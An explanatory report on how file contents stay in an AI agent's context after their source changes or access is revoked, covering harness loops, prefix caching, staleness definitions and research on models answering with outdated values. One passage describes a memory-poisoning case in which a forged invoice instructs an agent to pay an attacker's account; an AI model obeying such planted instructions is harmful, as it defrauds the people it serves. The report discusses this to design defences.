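# Data that stays in an AI agent's context after its source has changed

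## How file contents enter an agent's context and stay there

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as file reads and shell commands and receiving the results. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take a request in ordinary language ("fix the failing tests"), then open files, run programs and edit code until the job is finished. When an agent reads a file, a tool returns the contents and the software around the model pastes them into the model's input as text. If someone later edits the file, deletes it or revokes the agent's access to it, the pasted text does not change.

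The context is all the text the model receives for one call: instructions, conversation, tool results and the model's own earlier output. The harness is the software that runs the tools, stores the history and assembles each context. An observation is text in the context that a tool returned at one moment. Its source is the file, database record or web page the text came from.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a small real case in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds the first input from permission rules, tool descriptions, a note giving the working directory, and the user's request. The model responds with a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command and adds three items to the end of the input: the model's reasoning,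 the tool request, and the text that the command printed. It then calls the model again with the entire extended input. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one user request, until the model produces a message with no tool request, which goes to the user.

Putting file contents into an agent's context and keeping them there can take very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a teaching agent called Ark whose complete loop takes 18 lines of Python. The loop gets the next tool request from the model, stops if the request is "finish", and otherwise runs the tool and appends the request and its result to a list.

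The list is necessary because the model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that every new message triggers a request containing the system prompt, the project's instructions, and every earlier message and tool result. The agent seems like one continuous mind to a user over an hour-long chat because the harness keeps these records.

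Some providers will store the conversation themselves. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a feature, in beta in late 2026, that keeps the conversation on the server so that each later request sends only the new messages. OpenAI offers a comparable option but still bills all the earlier tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models process) as input on every call. These features move the storage from the user's machine to the provider's, but they don't give the model a memory or connect the stored text to the files it came from.

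### Stored copies and live reads

Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, write the history of a run after *t* steps as a sequence of triples:

Hₜ = (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here *r* is the model's reasoning at a step, *a* is the action it requested and *o* is the observation that came back. The next model call receives the initial prompt *p* followed by the history Hₜ. The history is append-only, so each step adds a triple at the end and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If action *i* reads a file whose content at that step is c(i), then oᵢ = c(i). For example, if action 3 read the file, the third observation is still c(3) at step 40, even if c(40) is different. An observation is stale when it no longer matches a fresh read of its source.

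The result of each file read stays in the agent's context as it was at the time of reading, even if the file on disk later changes. The model writes new tool calls based on these earlier results, but the harness runs them against the current files.

Editing a file often reveals that the agent's copy of it is out of date. Claude Code's edit tool replaces one exact string with another, and Anthropic specifies that it looks for the old string in the file's current content. If the model copied that string from an outdated observation, it may not be there. Zheng and colleagues describe a speech-recognition project in which the agent read a file in its second cycle, modified it in the third, then tried another edit based on the second-cycle copy, and the edit failed. An answer in prose gets no such check, because the agent can write it without accessing the file.

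Agents sometimes read the same file more than once. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, 834 of the 3,207 file reads (26%) by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, repeated an earlier read. These repeats had several causes: the file had changed, the earlier copy was buried in a long prompt, or the agent wanted to confirm that its own edit had worked. The 26% figure is therefore not a rate of staleness. In an append-only history, a repeated read also leaves the first copy in place, so the context then contains both copies.

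### A free-shipping threshold

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an agent that maintains a small online shop. Orders ship free when their total is at least `FREE_SHIPPING_THRESHOLD`, a number in a configuration file. The agent reads the file while the number is 100. Someone then lowers it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no.

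The run needs at least three model calls. In the table, *p* is the initial prompt with the request to look over the project, *m* is the agent's message saying that it has done so, and *q* is the later question about the order.

| Moment | Threshold in the file | Context the model receives | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 100 | p | r₁, and a₁: read the configuration file |
| Second call | 100 | p, r₁, a₁, o₁ (threshold = 100) | m: the project files are read |
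| Someone edits the file | 100 becomes 50 | no call takes place | none |
| Third call | 50 | p, r₁, a₁, o₁ (threshold = 100), m, q | "No, 60 is below the threshold" |

Between the first and second calls, the harness runs the read and appends o₁. At that point the copy in the context matches the file. The edit then changes the file but not the copy, and the context contains no record of the edit because the harness appends only user messages, model output and tool results. The third context is the second one with *m* and *q* appended.

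The model's error was to answer a question about the present from an earlier observation, without requesting another read. An order of 60 does not reach a threshold of 100, and a careful person with only that context would give the same answer. The number 50 appears nowhere in the model's input, so better reasoning could not recover it. If the model had requested another read, the harness would have appended an o₂ containing 50, and the context would then have held both values, which creates a separate problem. If the model had run the shop's checkout code in a shell, the program would have loaded 50 from the disk and approved the free shipping.

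A harness can alert the model when a file it has read changes. Claude Code does this by appending a reminder to the conversation, and leaves the model to reread the file if the task requires it. In the shop example, the reminder would appear somewhere after o₁, and the old threshold would remain above it.

A harness can also discourage the model from rereading files. Ark's system prompt tells the model not to repeat a read unless it still lacks information, and to continue from the earlier result in the history. This is a sensible way to save money, and it is fairly safe in Ark because Valente has the agent work on a private copy of the project directory. In a directory that other people are editing, the same instruction would lead the model to rely on the earlier result even when the file had since changed.

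### What changes the files, and when permissions apply

The most obvious source of changes is the user, such as a developer who corrects a setting by hand while the agent works. Code formatters rewrite files when someone saves them, and switching branches in version control can replace hundreds of files in a second. Where several agents share a project, one may update a file that another has already read. Liu and colleagues also point to sources other than files, including databases, where an outside transaction can alter a record after the agent's query, and the status of GitHub issues and Slack documents, which agents reach through connected tools.

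An agent's own edits also make its earlier reads out of date. This case is somewhat easier in principle, because the edit is in the history too and the model could work out the current content by applying the edit to the old copy. It is harder when the agent runs a shell command that rewrites files as a side effect and prints only "done".

Some file contents enter the context without a tool request from the model. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and keeps them in memory. According to Anthropic, edits made to the main instruction file during the session take effect only after the user clears the conversation, compacts it (replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary), or restarts the program.

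Permission checks also happen only at the time of access. An operating system checks whether a program may open a file when the program tries to open it. Claude Code likewise checks its rules about particular files and commands when the model attempts a call, and if a rule forbids the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. Neither check runs when the model later uses text already in its context, because the model isn't reading the file again.

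If the shop's owner, instead of lowering the threshold, had forbidden the agent to read the configuration file, a new read would fail. But the third call would still contain o₁, and the model could still quote the number 100 from it. The file's contents can remain available even after the program closes, because resuming a saved Claude Code session restores the full context of the earlier turns, including the files that the agent had read.

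### Why harnesses keep old results

The first reason to keep old observations is that a stateless model has no other record of what it has already done. An agent that lost its tool results after each step would keep opening the same file. Harnesses differ in how much they retain. Claude Code and Codex send the full history until it approaches the model's context limit, and then compact it. Ark sends only the four most recent steps, along with a short list of the files and searches already covered. A copy of a file in Ark therefore drops out after four more steps, even if it is still current and the task still needs it.

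The second reason is money. If every call resends everything, the work grows with the square of the number of calls. Take a run of 50 calls in which each call's input is 1,000 tokens longer than the last, starting from 1,000. The model has to process

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens,

although the final context holds only 50,000. Providers avoid most of this by prefix caching. The computation for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so when a new input begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the stored computation for that opening stretch (the prefix) and process only the rest. Bolin points out that with cache hits the cost of running the model grows linearly with the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic puts the price of cached tokens at roughly 10% of the normal input rate. The example run then costs about as much as 172,500 ordinary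 tokens, leaving aside the separate rate for writing to the cache.

The provider caches its computation over text, so a cache hit means that the text matches text in a recent request. It doesn't show whether the file on disk still matches that text.

The match has to be exact, so if anything in the prefix changes, the provider must recompute everything after the change. Correcting an old observation in place can therefore require a lot of recomputation. If, just before the fiftieth call, the harness changed 100 to 50 near the start of the example run, the provider would have to process nearly all of the 50,000 tokens again instead of taking 49,000 of them from the cache. If the harness appended a notice at the end instead, the only extra tokens to process would be those in the notice. Codex also handles changes to its own settings this way. When the working directory changes mid-conversation,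 the harness appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old one in place.

The cost of rewriting earlier context varies, though, and some systems accept it to replace old copies. Cached prefixes expire after a period of inactivity, which in Claude Code is five minutes or an hour, depending on the plan and settings. Once the prefix has expired, the provider has to reprocess the whole history anyway, so correcting an old observation then would add almost nothing to the bill.

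## What it means for a copy in context to be stale or revoked

The agent in the free-shipping example held a stale copy because someone had changed the file after the agent read it. Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They write the context just before step *j* as

Cⱼ = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aⱼ₋₁, oⱼ₋₁),

where *p*, *a* and *o* are again the prompt, the tool calls and the observations. *R* stands for an external resource, and readᵢ(R) for the content that a read of *R* returns at step *i*, which enters the context as oᵢ. At a later step *j*,

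stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

This means the observation is still in the context but differs from what a read of the same resource would return at step *j*. A "read" is any tool call that produces an observation, including a database query.

An observation can be stale even if nobody performs the read at step *j*, so the harness and the model may have no sign of it. It can also be stale without doing harm, since Liu and colleagues count a failure only when the agent treats the observation as current evidence and produces output that contradicts the resource. For example, an agent doesn't fail in this sense if it has the old threshold in its context but spends the rest of its run correcting spelling mistakes.

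### Hard cases

If an agent reads a threshold of 100 from a file, and a colleague changes it to 50 and then back to 100, the agent's copy is stale only between the two edits, because the definition depends only on whether the contents match. If the agent instead read the file while it contained 50, its copy becomes stale when the colleague restores 100. Liu and colleagues' file-tracking software handles both cases correctly by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Software that compared modification times would wrongly flag the copy containing 100 as stale after the restoration.

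When an edit falls outside the lines an agent read, whether the agent's copy is stale depends on what counts as *R*. The edit changes *R* if *R* is the whole file, but not if it is only the passage the agent requested. In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) measured how much this choice can matter. They generated seven code repositories, each with 96 program behaviours that an agent had supposedly verified, and then changed some of the underlying values and logic. Tracking changes by file marked about 88 of the 96 behaviours as suspect, although the changes affected only about 17.

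Line ranges are also a problem for the definition. If someone inserts a line at the top of the file, a read of lines 10 to 20 returns different text. Taken literally, the definition then makes the agent's copy stale, even though the passage the agent saw is intact at lines 11 to 21. Liu and colleagues' software avoids this by searching for the passage in its new position. A harder problem is the reverse, where the copy still matches its source but the conclusion the agent drew from it is wrong. This can happen if a line further down sets the threshold a second time, or if the name the agent saw is an alias for a value defined in another file. The definition misses these cases because it covers only the text of an observation, not the facts that an agent infers from it.

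If the file has been deleted, readⱼ(R) has no content to return. If the error message counts as the result of the read, the copy is stale. If the read has no result, there is nothing to compare the copy with, and the definition doesn't determine whether the copy is stale. Deletion can also be partial. According to the Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, deleting a file removes its name, but the file continues to exist as long as any program has it open. A program that opened the shop's configuration file earlier could keep reading 100 from it while the agent's new read failed.

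Suppose a file and the agent's copy of it both contain 100, and the owner then withdraws the agent's permission to read the file. The agent's next read would be refused, while the owner's would return text identical to the copy. Whether the copy is stale depends on whose read is compared with it, which the definition leaves open. Neither answer captures the problem, which is that the agent should no longer use the copy even though it is accurate.

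Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. A user reported to the Linux kernel mailing list that a program could keep reading an open file after its permissions had changed, and Wagner (2009) replied that Unix is designed not to repeat the permission check at every read. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, the reason is efficiency, and some network file systems behave differently. A program loses this access when it closes the file, whereas an agent's copy remains usable for as long as the harness keeps sending it to the model.

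**A stale copy can still be an accurate record of the past.** Suppose an agent reads a 200-line server log and the server then adds a line. The agent's copy is stale because a fresh read would return 201 lines, but every line in it is still true. Similarly, a report of three test failures at step 12 remains a true record of that step after the agent fixes the code. CORVUS, a system by Zheng and colleagues for keeping an agent's file contents current, refreshes the files but leaves such records, including command outputs and error messages, unchanged in the history.

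Whether an old observation is useful also depends on the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe *PACMI*, a system for managing agents' long-term memory, using the example of a person who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney record should no longer guide restaurant recommendations, but it is the right answer to a question about where the person used to live. PACMI therefore marks the record as superseded and keeps its text. In the shop, a customer who was charged for shipping last week may want to know what the threshold was then, and an agent that had overwritten 100 with 50 would have lost that information.

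A developer may have changed a value from 100 to 50 in an editor without saving the file. The editor then shows 50 while the disk still holds 100, and either could be *R*. The *File System* page of the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to editors, describes a read in version 1 that includes unsaved changes. An agent that used this read would get 50, and a shell command run a moment later would print 100, although nobody had changed anything in between.

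In practice, agents mostly read from the disk. *ACP*, a bug report on the Cursor editor's forum, includes a script that offers the agent an editor's version of a file, but the agent reads from the disk anyway. Version 2 of the protocol, in preview since 20 November 2026, drops the editor read. benbrandt, who proposed removing it, explains that few editors and agents adopted it and that most agents kept their standard tools. Its removal makes *R* less ambiguous for the software, but a developer looking at the screen may still think the agent has the wrong number.

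### Four conditions with different remedies

The cases above mix several things that can be wrong with a copy. The table separates them and adds a category for content that was false from the start, which the definition excludes because the copy and the source agree.

| Condition | In the shop | What a fresh read returns | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is out of date | The file now contains 50 | The new value | Replace the copy, or keep it with a date as history |
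| The source is gone | Someone deleted the file | An error | Look for where the value went, or treat it as unconfirmed |
| The permission is withdrawn | The file still contains 100, but the agent may no longer read it | A refusal, or the same text if the harness has its own access | Stop using the copy and stop passing it on |
| The content was false from the start | The owner meant 50 and typed 100 | The same false value | Correct or reject the source, and recheck what relied on it |

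Keeping a copy perfectly up to date does not enforce a revoked permission, and could make the revocation less effective. If the harness rereads the file with the agent's permissions, the read fails, and the old text stays in the context unless the harness also removes it. If the harness uses its own, wider permissions, the read succeeds and gives the model the forbidden content again, possibly in a newer version than the agent ever had.

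When the source is gone, the agent may have nothing to refresh its copy from. Hsu and colleagues handle this with a third outcome besides "affected" and "unaffected". If a value has changed and the new one is unavailable, their system marks the earlier claim "unprovable" and withdraws it, but keeps the last working code, since losing the proof of something doesn't show that it is wrong. The shop's agent could likewise answer that the threshold was 100 when it last checked and that it can't confirm this now. A missing file at least causes an error when something tries to open it, as Hsu and colleagues point out, whereas a changed number can go unnoticed.

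Content that was false from the start has to be identified by some means other than rereading its source. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, describe an agent that summarises a forged invoice, including an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments, and weeks later pays the attacker. The invoice never changed, so rereading it would only confirm the account number. Once someone discovers the forgery, the conclusions the agent drew from the invoice also have to be re-examined. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes keeping a conclusion if at least one sufficient set of evidence for it contains nothing revoked. If the supplier's contract independently gives the same account number, the agent may still rely on the number. If the invoice was the only evidence, the agent should treat the number as "unknown" rather than "false", because a forged invoice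 can contain a true account number.

Comparing contents cannot detect a withdrawn permission or a forgery, so the harness needs another signal. Hu and colleagues' design, which nobody has yet implemented, attaches a counter to each item in the agent's memory. The counter rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the item, and anything derived from the item records the count at that time. When the owner reports the forged invoice, its counter goes from 0 to 1, and the summary that recorded 0 fails the next check even though no text has changed. The counter never goes down, so restoring an old saved state doesn't make the summary valid again. Because a correction and a revocation raise the same counter, a mismatch doesn't show whether the harness should fetch a new version or leave the source alone.

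In this report, revoking information means withdrawing permission to read or use it, whether or not the information has changed. Researchers use the word "revoked" loosely. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses it for a fact that newer information contradicts and that the memory system has marked invalid but kept, which is closer to being out of date.

An agent can also lose permission to act without losing permission to read. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) notes that a revocation may come after the agent's last observation, so the service that carries out an action must check the agent's authority when it does so. An agent can have the right bank account number but no longer be allowed to make the payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a draft internet specification, the Evidence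 Qualification Receipt, that likewise separates whether evidence is good enough from whether an action is authorised.

### The comparison with processor caches

Computer engineers dealt with a similar problem decades ago. Each core of a modern processor has a small, fast cache that holds copies of parts of main memory in blocks called cache lines. When one core changes a value, the copies in other caches become outdated. Cache coherence is the guarantee that a read returns the most recently written value. Liu and colleagues compare files and online services to main memory, and observations in an agent's context to cached copies.

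*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) develops the comparison for several agents that share documents, using MESI, a standard protocol named after its four states: Modified, Exclusive, Shared and Invalid. Suppose agents A and B have both read the shop's configuration file, so both copies are Shared. When B changes the threshold, B's copy becomes Modified and A's becomes Invalid. Once B has written the change back to the common store, B's copy is Shared again, and A has to fetch the file again before using it.

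Three techniques for keeping copies consistent with their source have counterparts in agent software. Version numbers or hashes let the software check whether a copy is current. Invalidation tells the holder that a copy is no longer valid, without sending the new content. Update propagation sends the new content itself, which can use many tokens when the copies are long texts. In Parakhin's example, sending an 8,192-token plan to five agents at each of 50 steps takes 5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens. In simulations with four agents, invalidating copies and fetching new ones on demand used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than resending everything. These simulations counted tokens without running any language models, so they support the token savings but did not test whether agents would answer correctly.

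Coherence also does not cover permissions. A separate component, the memory management unit, checks whether a program may access a piece of memory, and Hu and colleagues modelled ClawMMU on it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) does apply coherence methods to the credentials that agents use to access services. If a credential expires after a fixed time, a faster agent can make more calls after it is revoked. At 10 calls per second and a lifetime of 60 seconds, an agent could make 600. If the credential instead requires a new check after every 20 calls, the limit is 20 at any speed. Neither limit removes what earlier calls have already put into the context.

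### Where the comparison breaks down

A processor checks the state of a cache line before using its value, so it never uses a line marked Invalid. A language model has no such check and processes the entire context at every call. Parakhin calls this the "always-read objection" and replies that modern agents hold references to documents and fetch the contents only when needed. This reply works for documents the agent has not yet opened. Once a tool has returned a file's contents, an append-only history includes them in every later call, and the objection applies again. A harness can approximate the processor's behavior by removing or replacing the old copy between calls.

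It cannot do so in the middle of a call, and calls are slow. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, notes that theories of hardware consistency assume operations of limited duration, whereas a model may generate text for seconds or minutes. An observation can match its source when the call begins and be stale by the end. Liu and colleagues' definition moves from one step to the next, so it doesn't cover the change until the following step. Khan therefore defines a "stale generation" as one in which an agent reads a value, another agent writes a different one, and the first agent then commits its output.

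The largest difference from hardware is that an agent's earlier results become part of its next input. If a processor has loaded 100 and compared it with 60, invalidating the cache line won't reverse the result, but the processor doesn't reread that result as the agent does. After the harness has corrected the threshold in o₁, the agent's context still contains the sentence "No, 60 is below the threshold", with nothing to connect it to o₁. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows how information can outlast its original source, using an experiment that gave gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, only the last five messages of a conversation. The user's location still appeared in message 8, when message 1 was no longer in the model's context, because the messages in between had carried it forward.

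A cache protocol can find every copy of a value because each copy is tied to a memory address. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that dependencies between agents' memories are implicit, and that conflicts between those memories are often a matter of meaning. Wang and colleagues draw instead on truth maintenance systems, programs developed by AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. PACMI does something similar for an agent's memories, but the researchers annotated the links between memories by hand for its tests, and extracting such links from ordinary text is still future work.

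## Why a model can answer with the old value when it has the new one

If the shop's agent had reread the configuration file, its context would have held both thresholds, 100 and 50, and the model could still have answered "no" by using the 100. An old-value error is an answer that gives an earlier value of the right variable even though the current value is also in the context. Rereading a file supplies the missing information, but it also makes this error possible, because the error can occur only when both values are in the context.

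Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make this error in constructed tests and examined what happens inside the models when they do. Their paper, *When Context Changes*, calls the error "stale binding", where a binding is a variable paired with a value.

### Repeated overwrites

Their simplest test resembles a settings file that keeps changing. The prompt assigns one variable a series of values, with unrelated lines as padding, and the model has to give the last value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, answered 100 prompts at each of three lengths. With two old values in the prompt, it was right 91% of the time at 20 lines and 70% at 80 lines. With eight old values, its accuracy was 51% at 20 lines and 38% at 80. It made almost no mistakes on equally long prompts without overwrites, so length alone did not cause the errors, but it did make overwrites harder to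 handle.

Across these tests Qwen gave 333 wrong answers, and 331 of them were old values of the variable in question. The other two were values from elsewhere in the prompt. Larger models made the same mistake only after more overwrites. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o returned an old one in 7 of 50 prompts.

Psychologists call this kind of difficulty proactive interference, in which something learned earlier makes it harder to recall something learned later. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, had already adapted a standard memory experiment to language models. Their prompts contain 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and give each one between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. The model must then report the latest value in each category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered accuracy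 about as much as going from 100 to 200.

To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun kept the stream of updates the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% with all 46. Reporting more categories also gives the model more to track and write down, so the equally long prompts without overwrites are a cleaner comparison. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and in the models of that time, step-by-step reasoning generally did not help, nor did instructions to forget the earlier values. It helped much more to insert a fake exchange into the stream, in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 updates about as well as it handled 30 to 45 without it.

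Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average recall of the latest value fell from 94% when each category had 3 values to 3% when each had 300. But the models differed widely. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170 and OpenAI's o1 only 22, even though o1 was among the best at recalling the first value in each category.

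All three teams found that accuracy falls as old values of the same variable accumulate, and that wrong answers tend to be those old values. Their results differ on which old value the model gives. In the test by Guo and colleagues, it was usually a recent one. With eight old values, 44% of Qwen's old-value errors gave the most recent of them, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Wang and Sun found that models gave values from shortly before the latest one when there were few updates, and much earlier values as updates accumulated. Chattaraj and Raj found that errors tended to be early values even with only three values per category. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues used a single target variable, whereas the other two teams asked about 46 categories at once.

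Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no clear relation between size and recall of the latest value. Neither team found that a longer context window helped.

The same weakness appears in conversations. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues that includes instructions and preferences that the user later replaces. Models did well when there was nothing to disregard and struggled when there was, and a better memory in the easy case did not carry over to the hard one. Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 783 of the benchmark's questions about changing preferences. Its accuracy was about 70% both in free answers and in multiple choice. But old preferences made up 82% of the errors in free answers and only 29% in multiple choice, so a multiple-choice test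 can hide how readily a model returns to an old value. (GPT-4o assigned some of the labels for the free answers, so the 82% is less certain than the other figures.)

### Newer models and longer histories

Several newer reasoning models have largely solved the simple version of the problem. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 prompts in which an identifier, such as a meeting room or a storage bin, has 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of them, even when allowed to write a sentence of reasoning first. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34 right, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, answered correctly in all 50 dialogues of a separate check, but each dialogue had only one or four old values.

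*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) likewise found that frontier models scored 100% on explicit, templated updates with the full history in context. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations in which people mention changes more indirectly. A configuration file that an agent has read twice is closer to the templated case, because the same variable name appears beside both the old and the new value.

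Frontier models did much worse when they had to work out the current state from a long record of changes. Guo and colleagues built logs for a warehouse and for a software release system. Each log begins with 16 slots holding one item each, followed by 2,048 operations. An operation cycles the items among two, three or four slots, unless the log marks it as aborted or as a sandbox trial. The model must then name the item in one slot, without tools and doing all the work in text.

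OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In 13 of its 22 failures, Opus named an earlier occupant of the slot. In the other 9, it reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens before answering. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt just listed the final contents of the slots.

These failures differ from choosing 100 over 50 because the final contents of a slot never appear in the log. The model has to derive them from hundreds of moves, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong. In one failure, Opus traced an item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then picked the wrong slot at operation 514. The wrong answers were earlier occupants of the slot, but that is weak evidence of a bias toward old values. After so many moves, nearly every item has probably been in nearly every slot, so almost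 any wrong answer would be an earlier occupant.

A smaller experiment suggests that the amount of history to replay matters. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four trial logs, but it got all four right when Guo and colleagues inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. They did not run GPT-6 Astra on these logs. An agent with a shell could avoid the problem by replaying the log with a short program or by querying the system for its current state.

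These figures don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers constructed the prompts and chose how many updates to include, and 256 old values of one setting would be unusual in a real session. In BABILong and Entity Tracking, two existing benchmarks not designed around old values, old states accounted for only 1.4% and 26% of the errors, respectively. Guo and colleagues also tested four reasoning models on 96 procurement and scheduling decisions with changing requirements. Each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 cases. In the rest, the answer was unusable or missing, and no model clearly followed an outdated requirement.

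### Old and new values inside the model

These language models are transformers, and the one-way computation that makes prefix caching possible also prevents a later update from changing the model's internal representation of an earlier value. When the model processes the second observation, containing 50, its representation of the earlier 100 stays the same, with nothing to mark the number as out of date. The model has to work out later in the context which value applies, at the latest when it is about to write the answer.

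Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for the old and new values in the internal states of eight open models, using conversations in which a user changes a detail of a request. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. The probes identified the old value correctly 87% to 90% of the time at the place where the user mentioned it, and the new value 89% to 94% of the time at its own mention. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

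They also hid the mention of a value from the rest of the model's computation and measured how much less likely the model became to use that value. Its log-probability fell by an average of 14.7 when the value was still current and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. Hiding the only mention of a value should always make the model less likely to use it, but the smaller drop for replaced values indicates that an update weakens the old mention's influence without necessarily removing it.

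Guo and colleagues looked at the position where the model is about to answer, using the 1,200 generated dialogues at the core of their benchmark, CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory). The dialogues cover preferences in meals, music and learning styles. In one, the user says that visual learning works best, later switches to reading, and then mentions visual as an earlier choice. When asked for the current preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Over the whole set, it answered correctly 471 times and gave the old value 589 times.

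When Qwen gave an old value, a probe still assigned an average probability of 85% to the current one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%. The current value could therefore be recovered from the model's internal state even when the model answered incorrectly, although the probability was about 7 percentage points lower than when it answered correctly. This shows that the new value wasn't completely lost, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the result doesn't explain why the model gave the old value.

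The wording of the dialogues accounts for part of Qwen's high error rate. In half of them, the user says near the end that they are "still thinking about" the old value, which a reasonable reader could take as a change of mind. When the researchers replaced this with a statement that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current, accuracy on those 600 dialogues rose from 12% to 63%. Qwen still gave the old value in about a quarter of them.

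The position of such a mention matters too. In a separate comparison, the researchers moved the mention of the obsolete value closer to the question without changing any of the messages. Qwen's old-value answers rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave none in either arrangement. Agents often write these later mentions themselves. If the shop's agent wrote "the threshold is 100" in a plan, that sentence would be closer to the question than the original observation.

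### Attention drift

A transformer moves information between positions through attention heads, several in each layer. A head computes a query at the position where the answer begins and scores every earlier position by comparing the query with that position's key. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then collects information from the positions in those proportions. If most of the weight falls on the old threshold, the head mostly passes on 100.

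Guo and colleagues use the term *attention drift* for attention that gives old values priority over the current one. They measure it with the old-value share,

ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current),

where A_old is the total attention on the old values and A_current is the attention on the current one. If a head puts 6% of its attention on old thresholds and 4% on the current one, the share is 0.6. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average share was 19 percentage points higher in old-value errors than in correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1 point, which could be chance.

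The researchers also compared dialogues containing an update with equally long dialogues that had no conflicting values. In five models, the update shifted attention towards the old value, even when the model answered correctly.

To test whether attention helps cause the errors, the researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed and made a successful version of each by changing the variable names in the earlier assignments, so that those assignments no longer competed. All the values stayed in the same places. The researchers then copied parts of the model's computation from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap between the scores for the current and old answers this restored, with 100% meaning full recovery.

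Copying internal states from the late layers closed 78% of the gap on average, while copying them from the early and middle layers closed none of it. Copying only the keys of the old assignments closed 49% of the gap, and copying the key of the current assignment widened it by 21%. In this test, much of the problem was how well the old entries matched the question, and the model chose between the values late in its computation.

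Guo and colleagues examined individual attention heads more thoroughly in Pythia-160M, a very small research model. On these assignments, one head gave 75% of its attention to the current value when the model answered correctly and 40% when the model gave an old value. Removing a set of heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of such errors, compared with 9% for random sets of heads from the same layers.

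In Pythia, the choice between the old and new values can also go wrong after the update. Repairing the current value's key corrected 93% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value.

### A formula for one layer

Guo and colleagues use a simplified one-layer transformer to show how old values can win without any loss of information. Suppose the current value has an attention score s_c and the *k* old values have scores s₁ to s_k. The probability of choosing the current value is

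P(current) = exp(s_c/T) / [exp(s_c/T) + exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_k/T)],

where *T* is a constant that controls how strongly differences in score affect the weights. If all the old values have the same score, and the current value has *w* times the weight of each of them, this becomes

P(current) = w / (w + k).

With eight old values and equal scores, *w* is 1 and the current value has a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. If the current value has twice the weight of each old value, its probability is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. It is then the most likely single answer, but the model still gives an old value 80% of the time. To reach 90%, the current value would need 72 times the weight of each old value. With 256 old values, it would need 2,304 times.

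The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Only the values of one variable compete for attention.
- Their keys have the same content, so their scores differ only because of their positions.
- Each assignment has a different value.
- The model copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight, and no later computation changes the result.

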